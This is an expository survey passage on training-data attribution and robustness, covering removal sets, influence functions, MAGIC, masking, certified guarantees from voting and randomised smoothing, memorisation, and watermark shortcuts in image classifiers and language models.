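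Similarity was almost as good as the largest datamodels for choosing which training images to relabel. Giving wrong labels to fewer than 30 images reversed 47% of predictions when the images were chosen by similarity, 50% with datamodels from 300,000 networks, and 20% with TRAK from 100 networks. The exact choice of images may matter less for relabelling than for removal, because wrong labels on images that closely resemble the test image are strong evidence for the wrong class.

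These results also suggest why deleting up to 20 nearest neighbours had so little effect in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment. They may have deleted too few neighbours, and their similarity measure may have been weak. Singla and colleagues found that features from a network trained with labels, the kind Yadav and Chaudhuri used, gave larger removal sets than MoCo's features. Gradient similarity did better than MoCo's features for sets of fewer than 200 images, but worse overall.

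Singla and colleagues also applied their method to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection for which they thought datamodels would take too much computation. They chose 30 test images that networks usually classified correctly. Removing fewer than 130 of the roughly 1.3 million training images (less than about 0.01%) changed the prediction for 16 of the test images. For four of those, removing fewer than 16 was enough.

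Another way to save computation is to calculate the ranking on a smaller network. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, did this with TRAK. They scored the estimates by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses of networks trained on random subsets, a standard test called the linear datamodeling score. On ImageNet, estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller than the target were nearly as accurate as estimates from the target itself, scoring at least 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both scores are low, which Khaddaj et al. attribute to weaknesses in current methods and to randomness in training.

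### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, applies to a single training run with its randomness fixed. It calculates exactly how the trained model's output would respond to a small change in each training example's weight. It does this by following the effect of the change through every training step, whereas the influence function uses the curvature of the loss at the end of training.

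Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, including the network's parameters, and let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}$$

where the last factor is the direct effect of the weight on one step, with the previous state held fixed. The calculation runs backwards. It starts with the effect of the final parameters on the output, works out what each example contributed through the last step, and then moves to the step before. To avoid storing every state, it keeps a few and recomputes the others when it needs them.

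A model with one parameter shows what this gets right and wrong. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the value of one example. Example A has the value 4 and example B has the value 0, so the parameter moves to 2 and then back to 1. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the final value is

$$2w_A - w_A w_B$$

At full weight, the rate of change is 1 for A and −1 for B. The method therefore correctly predicts a final value of 0 without A and 2 without B. With both removed, it predicts $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$, but the parameter would have stayed at 0. The derivative is exact, but adding up the separate effects gives the wrong value, as it did for the crude lender.

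Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained, and compared the actual losses on test images with the losses their method had predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the share of training data removed rose to 20%.

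These tests used random subsets, but a removal set consists of the examples with the largest effects on one prediction, and a linear estimate may be much less accurate for those. Sorting examples by MAGIC's scores therefore may not find small removal sets, despite the high accuracy on random removals. The scores still give a promising ranking for the guided search, and one can check the resulting sets by retraining.

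For a single prediction on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes only three to five times as long as training one network, or about 15 minutes on one A100. Each further test example takes as long again, whereas datamodels reuse the same networks for all of them. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends MAGIC to many test examples at once, working with a matrix of each training example's influence on each test example.

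MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to the weights, and many standard training procedures don't. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, modified training so that it responds smoothly, and calculated these gradients for models with up to two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a simpler fix, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out anything the network learned from the data in those steps.

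### Removal tests on language models

Researchers have mostly tested removal in language models on fine-tuning data, because repeating the original training takes too much compute. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes many slightly different copies of a model by continuing its training with small random changes to the loss. A training example gets a high score for a test example if the two tend to have high losses in the same copies. The paper shows that this method approximates the influence function without computing the curvature.

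The DAUNCE paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples and tested it on 2,000 problems it could solve. Removing the 500 to 3,000 examples DAUNCE ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen by LoGra, another attribution method. The paper also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples and removed between 5,000 and 17,500 of them, with the largest removal leaving only an eighth of the data. Accuracy fell slightly less with DAUNCE than with LoGra when 5,000 examples were removed, and clearly more for larger removals. Both tests measured the fall in accuracy over a whole test set, so they don't give the smallest removal set for any one answer. The comparison with LoGra also doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen after removing random examples.

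Most other evaluations don't measure the effect of removal directly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests that retrain on random subsets from tests of whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even approximate retraining tests need hundreds of runs, too many for larger models, so its benchmark uses practical tasks, such as finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. No method was best at every task, and simple alternatives, such as asking a language model to classify the examples, sometimes did as well or better. Attribution methods did much worse when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.

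Finding such examples doesn't show that the model's behaviour depended on them. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested this by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that had become more common. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training examples for each behaviour in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest.

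For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for that behaviour did not make the model use them less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the use of bold text either. Removing examples according to one ranking seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that fine-tuning run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, so the model scored low on every behaviour.

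Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and a model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not acquire it. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data.

To check that their methods could work at all, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

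| Ranking | Risky examples among those removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's internal activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on internal activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The influence method removed more of the planted risky examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained on its filtered data gave twice as many harmful answers. Counting the planted examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect substitute for retraining.

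Rosser and Lee think that most of the seven behaviours already existed in the model before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, though some were weaker. If they are right, the examples are redundant, much like the fifty identical supporters in the nearest-neighbour case, and a removal set would have to include most of the fine-tuning data. If the model already behaves this way before fine-tuning, that data may contain no removal set. Filtering worked somewhat better on an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text. The experiments used a 1% sample of the full fine-tuning data and updated only a small set of added parameters, so full-scale fine-tuning might give different results.

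*From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training data. An influence ranking for these models is therefore best treated as a guess until retraining confirms it.

### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Testing a different set of examples then takes one run of the model instead of retraining, so fitting datamodels takes far less computation. In *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, Nguyen and Wong fitted datamodels to randomly chosen prompts drawn from a pool of about 1,500 examples, aiming to use each example about ten times. With 50 examples per prompt, that would take 300 prompts.

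The method for reversing a prediction starts with a prompt that contains one example of each class. It then adds examples until the answer changes, choosing those with the most positive weights if the original answer was wrong and the most negative if it was right. With the model Mistral-7B, fewer than eight examples reversed 63% of predictions on AG News, a news-classification dataset. For a set of programming problems, seven examples changed whether the answer was correct in 45% of cases. Even for trivia questions, which depend on facts from the model's original training, eight examples did so in up to 25% of cases.

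Nguyen and Wong also call these sets "data support", but they find them by adding examples to a nearly empty prompt. A set that reverses the answer when added is evidence for the opposite answer, just as relabelled training examples are. It need not contain any example that the original answer depended on. To find a removal set for a prompt, one would start with the full prompt and delete examples until the answer changed.

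## How close the answers come to the true minimum

When a search finds a change that reverses a prediction, the size of that change is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would do so. Such a change may also exist even if the search finds none. Showing that a prediction is hard to reverse requires proving a lower bound, which is a size below which no change reverses it.

### What a failed search can miss

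Random testing is a poor way to find small input changes that alter a prediction. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) explains how a classifier can withstand large random changes and still fail on a tiny one chosen to fool it. In a linear classifier, only movement along the weight vector $w$ changes the score, and a random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly at right angles to $w$. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore typically takes about $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55. A million random changes, each ten times as long as the smallest one that alters the prediction, would almost certainly all fail.

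Following the gradient works much better, but it can also miss changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that many defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. For small networks, verification software can find the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used such software to check Carlini and Wagner's attack, and found that the attack's changes were often within 6.6% to 13% of the smallest possible.

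Trying every removal set takes far too long, so practical searches take shortcuts. Many add up the effects of removing each example individually.

### Why adding up individual effects misleads

*Most Influential Subset Selection* shows that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression, where retraining has no randomness. It attributes the failures to errors in the influence estimates and to the fact that removing several examples together can have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects.

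The influence function leaves out the division by $1 - h$, where $h$ is an example's leverage, so it can rank examples in the wrong order. For instance, an example with an estimated effect of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of about 1.1, while one with an estimated effect of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of 1.8. A search that sorts by the estimates would still choose the first example over the second.

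Correcting each estimate for leverage does not solve the second problem. The paper plots a regression with two pairs of points. One pair lies far from the fitted line, and its members have the largest individual effects. The other pair has high leverage, and removing both of its members has the largest joint effect. A small invented dataset behaves in the same way. Suppose a lender fits a line through the origin to 14 past cases, each with one feature and one outcome:

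- two identical cases, A, with feature 3 and outcome 100
- two identical cases, B, with feature 1 and outcome 120
- ten cases with feature 1 and outcome 0

The slope is the sum of feature times outcome, 840, divided by the sum of squared features, 30. An applicant whose feature value is 1 therefore scores 28. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20.5.

| Cases removed | Applicant's score |
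|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| One A | 25.7 |
| One B | 24.8 |
| Both B | 21.4 |
| One A and one B | 21.0 |
| Both A | 20.0 |

Removing a B lowers the score more than removing an A, so a search that ranks the cases only once removes both Bs first. The applicant is still approved, so the search has to remove a third case, even though the smallest set that reverses the decision is the two As.

Each A hides the other's influence, because the copy that remains still holds the line in place. Statisticians call this masking. For $c$ identical examples, each with leverage $h$, the paper proves that

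$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

Each A has a leverage of $9/30 = 0.3$, so removing both has $2 \times 0.7/0.4 = 3.5$ times the effect of removing one. With a leverage of 0.48, the ratio would be 26. The ratio grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$, so a group of near-duplicates can have a very large effect even if each one seems unimportant.

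The effects of removing different data points can also offset each other. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) give an example from a regression of national income on how rugged a country's terrain is. Removing the Seychelles changed the estimate for Africa by 0.077, but removing both the Seychelles and Lesotho changed it by only 0.046. A search that assumes effects add up can therefore enlarge its set and end up with a smaller effect.

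Datamodels also add up one weight per example, and Ilyas and colleagues do not expect their predictions to be right for every subset. High scores on standard tests offer limited reassurance. *Most Influential Subset Selection* notes that one such test, the linear datamodeling score, also assumes additive effects, so a method may score well partly because it makes the same assumption.

### What adaptive selection repairs

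An adaptive search removes the most influential case, refits the model, recalculates every effect and repeats. In the example above, it first removes a B. Removing an A next would bring the score to 21.0, and removing the other B would bring it to 21.4, so it removes the A. This is an improvement, but the applicant is still approved, and the search again needs to remove a third case because it never undoes its first removal, which was wrong.

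*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves a similar result for its own setting. Adaptive selection finds the best pair under cancellation, provided that the pair includes the most influential single example, but it can fail when there are clusters of duplicates. In the paper's experiments on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, adaptive selection had a larger average effect than one-pass selection for every set size tested.

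Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They tested whether several methods could detect that dropping less than 1% of the data would change the sign of a regression coefficient. Adaptive selection with exact effects was the only method that passed all their tests on synthetic and real data, and it was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than methods based on mathematical optimisation. The two findings are compatible because good results on realistic data do not rule out failure on other datasets. The adaptive search needs only one refit per removal for least squares, but for a neural network each refit means training again, usually several times.

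Another option is the second-order formula the paper suggests, which adds a term to the influence estimate for how pairs of examples interact. For the two As, the formula raises the estimated effect from 3.2 to 5.1, but the true effect is 8. Its estimate for the two Bs is 6.5, so it would still choose the wrong pair.

### Scoring a set by the information it carries

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole set of training examples at once by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them. A trained network doesn't give a variance for its output, so the paper approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that does. The Gaussian process treats two inputs as similar if changing the network's parameters affects the outputs on both in similar ways. If the variance at $x$ is $v$ with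 all the data and $v_{-S}$ without the set $S$, the information lost is $\tfrac12 \ln(v_{-S}/v)$.

This score can detect masking. Suppose the only relevant training examples are two exact copies of $x$, and the variance is 1 with neither copy, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. Removing one copy loses 0.20 units of information and removing the other loses a further 0.35, whereas an additive score would count 0.20 for each copy.

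Information loss takes a lot of computation, and greedily choosing examples to maximise it has no guarantee of getting close to the maximum. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, which is how much uncertainty a set of examples would remove if it were the only training data. Here the first copy adds 0.35 and the second only 0.20. Because information gain has diminishing returns, greedy selection always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for a set of the same size. After each choice, the method subtracts what the chosen examples already explain about $x$ and looks for the best match to the rest, so near-duplicates rank lower.

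Avoiding near-duplicates helps choose varied examples, but reversing a prediction may require removing every copy. The guarantee also doesn't cover information loss. The paper proves that gain and loss agree when the assumed noise is very large, but in that limit both become a sum with one term per example, so the interactions between examples disappear. Both scores also ignore the training labels, so neither shows whether an example supports or opposes the prediction.

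In removal tests on CIFAR-10, where every method could remove only images of the test image's class, the information scores reversed the most predictions, with TRAK very close behind. The information scores had a clear lead on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On a text task, an approximate influence function did better than they did for small removals. In another test, Tailor and colleagues planted 50 mislabelled images per class, each marked with a small pattern. Information loss ranked all 50 relevant images at the top, while the approximate influence function found only 6% of them. But ranking images by similarity found 98.5%, so methods had little need to account for interactions in this test.

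Additive scores also do badly at choosing which examples to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), networks trained on the examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest did worse than networks trained on random examples, because the selection left out whole classes. Tailor and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. With 500 training images, accuracy was 35.3% when information gain was used to choose them, 30.8% when they were chosen at random, and 23.2% when the approximate influence function was used. Requiring equal numbers of images from each class removed much of the influence function's disadvantage.

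### Is the set's influence more than chance would produce?

A search picks the most influential set out of an enormous number, so the set it finds will have a large influence even in ordinary data. A small removal set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the data. Konrad and Kuschnig developed a test for whether the set's influence is larger than chance would produce.

They set the suspect examples aside, divide the rest of the data into blocks and find the most influential set in each block. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes how the largest of many random quantities varies, and adjust it for the size of the full dataset. In most cases this is a Gumbel distribution, with a location $a$ and a scale $b$. The probability of a maximum influence of at least $\Delta$ is then

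$$p = 1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\Delta - a)/b}\big)$$

For the Seychelles and Lesotho together, $\Delta = 0.046$, $a = 0.036$ and $b = 0.007$, so $p$ is about 0.21 and the influence is unremarkable. For the Seychelles alone, $p$ is below 0.001. If the data contain extreme values and the set has a fixed size, the test uses a heavier-tailed distribution, which makes large influences less surprising.

Removing a set of data points can reverse a conclusion even when the set's influence isn't excessive. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 changed one race coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, a statistically significant effect of the opposite sign. This change was within normal variation, according to the test. A different set of 17 students did have excessive influence ($p = 0.019$), although removing it changed the coefficient only to −0.022. By the same reasoning, a removal set that reverses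 a loan decision isn't in itself evidence of bad data.

The theory covers only linear regression, so it does not yet provide a test for the classifiers discussed earlier. The influential sets in each block also come from a greedy search, whose errors affect the $p$-value.

### A lower bound from voting

*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) argues that claims of robustness need lower bounds, and develops algorithms for least squares. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) notes that the same kind of analysis can address a single prediction. For other models, one can in principle retrain without each possible set of training examples. If every model trained without one example agrees with the original, no single removal can reverse the prediction. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends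 this method to larger sets, but the number of models grows quickly. For CIFAR-10, ruling out single removals takes 50,000 extra models, and ruling out pairs takes another 1.25 billion.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by building a different kind of classifier. It splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one network on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so removing one example never moves another. The method also fixes the random seeds and the order of the data. Removing an example can therefore change only one network's vote.

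Suppose the winning class has $n_A$ votes and a rival has $n_B$. In the worst case, each removal turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival, which narrows the gap by two. After $\rho$ removals, the winner has at least $n_A - \rho$ votes and the rival has at most $n_B + \rho$. The winner is therefore safe against any

$$\rho \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

removals, where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest of these numbers applies. For example, if 50 networks give the winner 30 votes and its closest rival 11, no nine removals can change the result, because the winner would still lead by at least 21 to 20. Ten removals might reverse it, but only if each one changed a different network's vote in the worst possible way. The smallest removal set could be much larger. The same bound applies to adding examples,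 or to any mixture of additions and removals.

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger guarantee, which can never exceed $k/2$ removals with $k$ networks, but leaves each network with less data. On CIFAR-10, 50 networks with about 1,000 images each reached 70% accuracy as a group. With 1,000 networks, accuracy fell to 45%. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction needs at least $n$ examples, no method can withstand more than about $N/n$ harmful changes to a training set of $N$ examples. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the individual networks learn from as few examples as possible.

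Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same networks. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) hold a second vote between the two leading classes, using the networks' scores for each class, and report guarantees 12% to 27% better than the previous best. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) strengthens guarantees against relabelling by calculating how many wrong labels it would take to change each network's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. This calculation can be exact for sufficiently wide networks.

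### A lower bound from random noise

Cohen and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the input distance by a similar kind of vote, called randomised smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of the input, classify each copy and return the most common class. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value. With two classes, if the winning class has probability $p_A$ under this noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

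$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the noisy copies get the winning class, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would give the observed $p_A$. For a move in a given direction, this classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the move. The noise along that direction is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input for the winning class to have probability $p_A$. A shorter move doesn't cross the boundary, so more than half of the noise around the new point still falls on the winning class's side. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ gives the winning class at least as much probability after the move.

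In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and allowed a 0.1% chance that a radius was too large. With these settings, the guaranteed radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label.

The table compares both kinds of guarantee on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of that size.

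| Model | Accuracy | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 50 networks | 70% | 50% against 9 removals |
| Vote of 250 networks | 56% | 50% against 5 removals |
| Vote of 1,000 networks | 45% | under 50% for any number |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.12$ | 83% | 60% within 0.25, none within 0.5 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 77% | 61% within 0.25, 42% within 0.5 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 66% | 55% within 0.25, 43% within 0.5 |
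| Smoothed, $\sigma = 1$ | 47% | 41% within 0.25, 34% within 0.5 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the range, or a hundred values to change by 5% of the range each. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) improved certified accuracy within a distance of 0.5 by 6.4% over an earlier method that removes the noise before classifying.

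The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) used rounding to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though a change of length 1 or less reversed every prediction. The classifier was built to fail, but it shows that rounding can break the guarantee in an implementation.

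### Which model the guarantees cover

Both guarantees apply to the voted or smoothed model, not to an ordinary network trained on the same data. For relabelling, Levine and Feizi also built a voting model that learns from all the images without labels and divides only the labels among 1,000 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it classified at least half of the test images correctly no matter which 392 training labels were wrong. In ordinary networks, by contrast, Ilyas and colleagues reversed half of the predictions with 35 wrong labels. However, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* found that voting can fail to reflect the robustness of the kind of network it uses.

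Smoothing can change the prediction. In an example adapted from Cohen and colleagues, a classifier with one feature returns "refuse" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "approve" everywhere else. With $\sigma = 1$, a noisy copy of any input falls in the refusal range at most 45% of the time, so the smoothed classifier always approves, even at zero, where the original refuses. The certified radius at zero is only 0.12, although no change to the input could reverse the smoothed decision. For a two-class linear classifier, however, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the certified radius computed with the exact $p_A$ equals the true distance to the boundary.

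A lender that wants a guarantee about its actual decisions would therefore have to make them with the voted or smoothed model and accept any loss of accuracy. It could then search for changes that reverse that model's decisions, and use them with the guarantee to bound the true minimum. If the vote guarantees that removing nine or fewer examples won't reverse a decision, and retraining without a particular set of 40 does reverse it, the smallest removal set has between 10 and 40 examples.

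## What each explanation shows about reliance on data and on features

A removal set and an input counterfactual support different conclusions about the same prediction. If retraining without a few examples reverses the prediction, the prediction depended on the presence of those examples, given the rest of the data and the training procedure. If changing a few features reverses it, the trained model is sensitive to those features near this input.

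A removal set consists of whole examples, which usually have many features in common, and the reversed prediction doesn't show which of these the model used. An input counterfactual identifies features the model responds to, but not why it responds to them. The model may have learned this response from thousands of examples or from a handful, or the response may be an accident of one training run.

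### A watermark learned from thirty images

Image classifiers sometimes learn to recognise a watermark instead of the object. About a fifth of the horse pictures in *PASCAL VOC*, a standard photograph collection, have a watermark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) shows a model that responded to this watermark more than to the horse. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an ImageNet classifier that uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

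An invented example shows what each explanation would reveal. It has the same form as a two-feature regression that Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, solve exactly. A classifier separates horses (labelled 1) from cars (labelled −1) using two features. The outline $s$ is 1 if it looks like a horse, −1 if it looks like a car and 0 if the picture shows no outline. The watermark $w$ is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The training set contains:

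- 990 pictures without a watermark, whose outline matches the label in 790 cases and contradicts it in 200
- thirty close-ups of horses by one photographer, all watermarked and none showing an outline

The score is $as + bw$, and a positive score means "horse". Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $10(a^2 + b^2)$. No training picture has both an outline and a watermark, so each weight has its own formula:

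$$a = \frac{790 - 200}{990 + 10} = 0.59, \qquad b = \frac{30}{30 + 10} = 0.75$$

A watermarked picture of a car with a clear outline scores $-0.59 + 0.75 = 0.16$, so the classifier calls it a horse.

The only input counterfactual erases the watermark, which lowers the score to −0.59. Changing the outline would not help, because it already counts towards "car". Leaving $r$ of the close-ups out of training changes $b$ to $(30 - r)/(40 - r)$. Without fifteen of them, $b$ is 0.60 and the score is still positive, at 0.01. Without sixteen, $b$ is 0.583 and the prediction becomes "car". Any sixteen of the thirty close-ups will do, and no smaller set works, so there are about 145 million minimal removal sets.

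Suppose the close-ups all show brown horses on grass, and the misclassified car is brown and parked on grass. An analyst who sees only the removal set could easily blame the colour or the grass. If the analyst then added thirty more close-ups by the same photographer to teach the classifier more about brown horses, $b$ would rise to 0.86 and the classifier would be more confident in its mistake. An analyst who sees only the input counterfactual would suspect the watermark, but might assume that it is common in the training data, when only 3% of the pictures have it, or that it is absent from the training data and merely obscures the car.

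A third test would settle the matter. It combines the two kinds of change by altering features in the training data. Erasing the watermark from the thirty training pictures and retraining reduces $b$ to zero, and the prediction becomes "car". Recolouring the horses and retraining changes neither $b$ nor the prediction.

Both explanations can also miss the watermark. A watermarked horse with a clear outline scores $0.59 + 0.75 = 1.34$, with 0.59 from the outline and 0.75 from the watermark. Erasing the watermark leaves the prediction at "horse", and so does retraining without any of the thirty close-ups. The smallest removal set has 621 pictures, including 591 with no watermark. A large removal set therefore shows only that other evidence was enough without the watermark, and the model may still have relied on it.

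Heat maps of important pixels are a less reliable way to detect a learned watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks' accuracy, measured by how often they ranked a random dog above a random cat, was 92% on test images with the same pattern of watermarks but 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so they had learned to use it. But five popular heat-map methods highlighted the watermark almost as strongly in networks trained with an uninformative watermark or none. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance that the methods gave to that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the network had learned to use the watermark.

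An input counterfactual avoids this error because it tests directly whether erasing the watermark reverses the prediction. A reversal still doesn't prove that the model learned the watermark. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half of the test images had one (87% compared with 90%), perhaps because the watermark partly obscures the picture.

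### Predictions that depend on a single example

How often does a prediction depend on just one training image? Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by how much likelier a network is to classify a test image correctly when one particular example is in the training set. If $h$ is the trained network, the influence of example $i$ on a test image $x$ with label $y$ is

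$$\Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D)}[h(x) = y] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D \setminus \{i\})}[h(x) = y]$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. They call an example memorised to the extent that it influences the network's prediction for itself. A mislabelled picture, for instance, may get its assigned label only if the network saw that label in training.

Estimating these numbers by leaving out one example at a time would require millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They then looked for test images on which a memorised training image of the same class had an influence of at least 0.15.

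| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images with such an influence | 33 (0.3%) | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Of these, influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing a training image with an influence of 0.15 lowers the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points, which is often too little to reverse the prediction. These counts therefore show that some predictions depend heavily on one training image, but not how many have a removal set of one. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and those 888 images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

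Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, so the strongest cases partly reflect how people assembled the collections. Most of the others were between unusual pictures that looked alike. Feldman and Zhang attribute these to the "long tail" of rare kinds of object within each class. If the training set has only one picture of a rare kind of bobsled, a network that doesn't memorise it will probably misclassify another picture of that kind.

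A method that needs less compute retrains only the last layer of a network already trained on all the data. This method identified 38 strongly memorised examples in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 identified by retraining whole networks. Most memorisation therefore happens in the earlier layers, which is a serious problem for influence estimates that hold those layers fixed.

Later experiments support the long-tail explanation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applied the same kind of estimate to a digit dataset in which some 9s were rare, and each of the ten most memorised 9s appeared only once in the training set. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation while training on a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately uneven size. The network failed to learn classes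 with fewer than 80 training images, and accuracy on larger classes improved only in some cases.

Memorisation can also strengthen a model's reliance on a misleading feature. According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), a network that combines such a feature with memorisation can reduce its training error to zero before it learns a better feature. For example, a network might use a watermark to classify most of its training pictures and memorise the exceptions. It would then have no remaining training error from which to learn the outline. The removal set for a later mistake would contain watermarked pictures, but it would not show that the network had stopped learning too early.

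### Similar images that make no difference

A prediction does not necessarily depend on the training images that most resemble the input. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, tested whether a similar dependence holds for diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them. They combined about 22 networks, each trained on roughly half of the data, and assigned every training image to a different selection of networks. To remove an image's influence, they switched off every network that had trained on it. They did not need to retrain the remaining networks, which together had trained on all the other images.

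When a model was trained on a few hundred images, the one whose removal most changed a generated picture usually looked like that picture. With thousands of training images, influence and resemblance were less closely linked. In a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training digits that were almost identical to generated ones, yet removing them made no visible difference. In another experiment, they divided about 60,000 black-and-white digits into 190 groups. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one group left every pixel unchanged.

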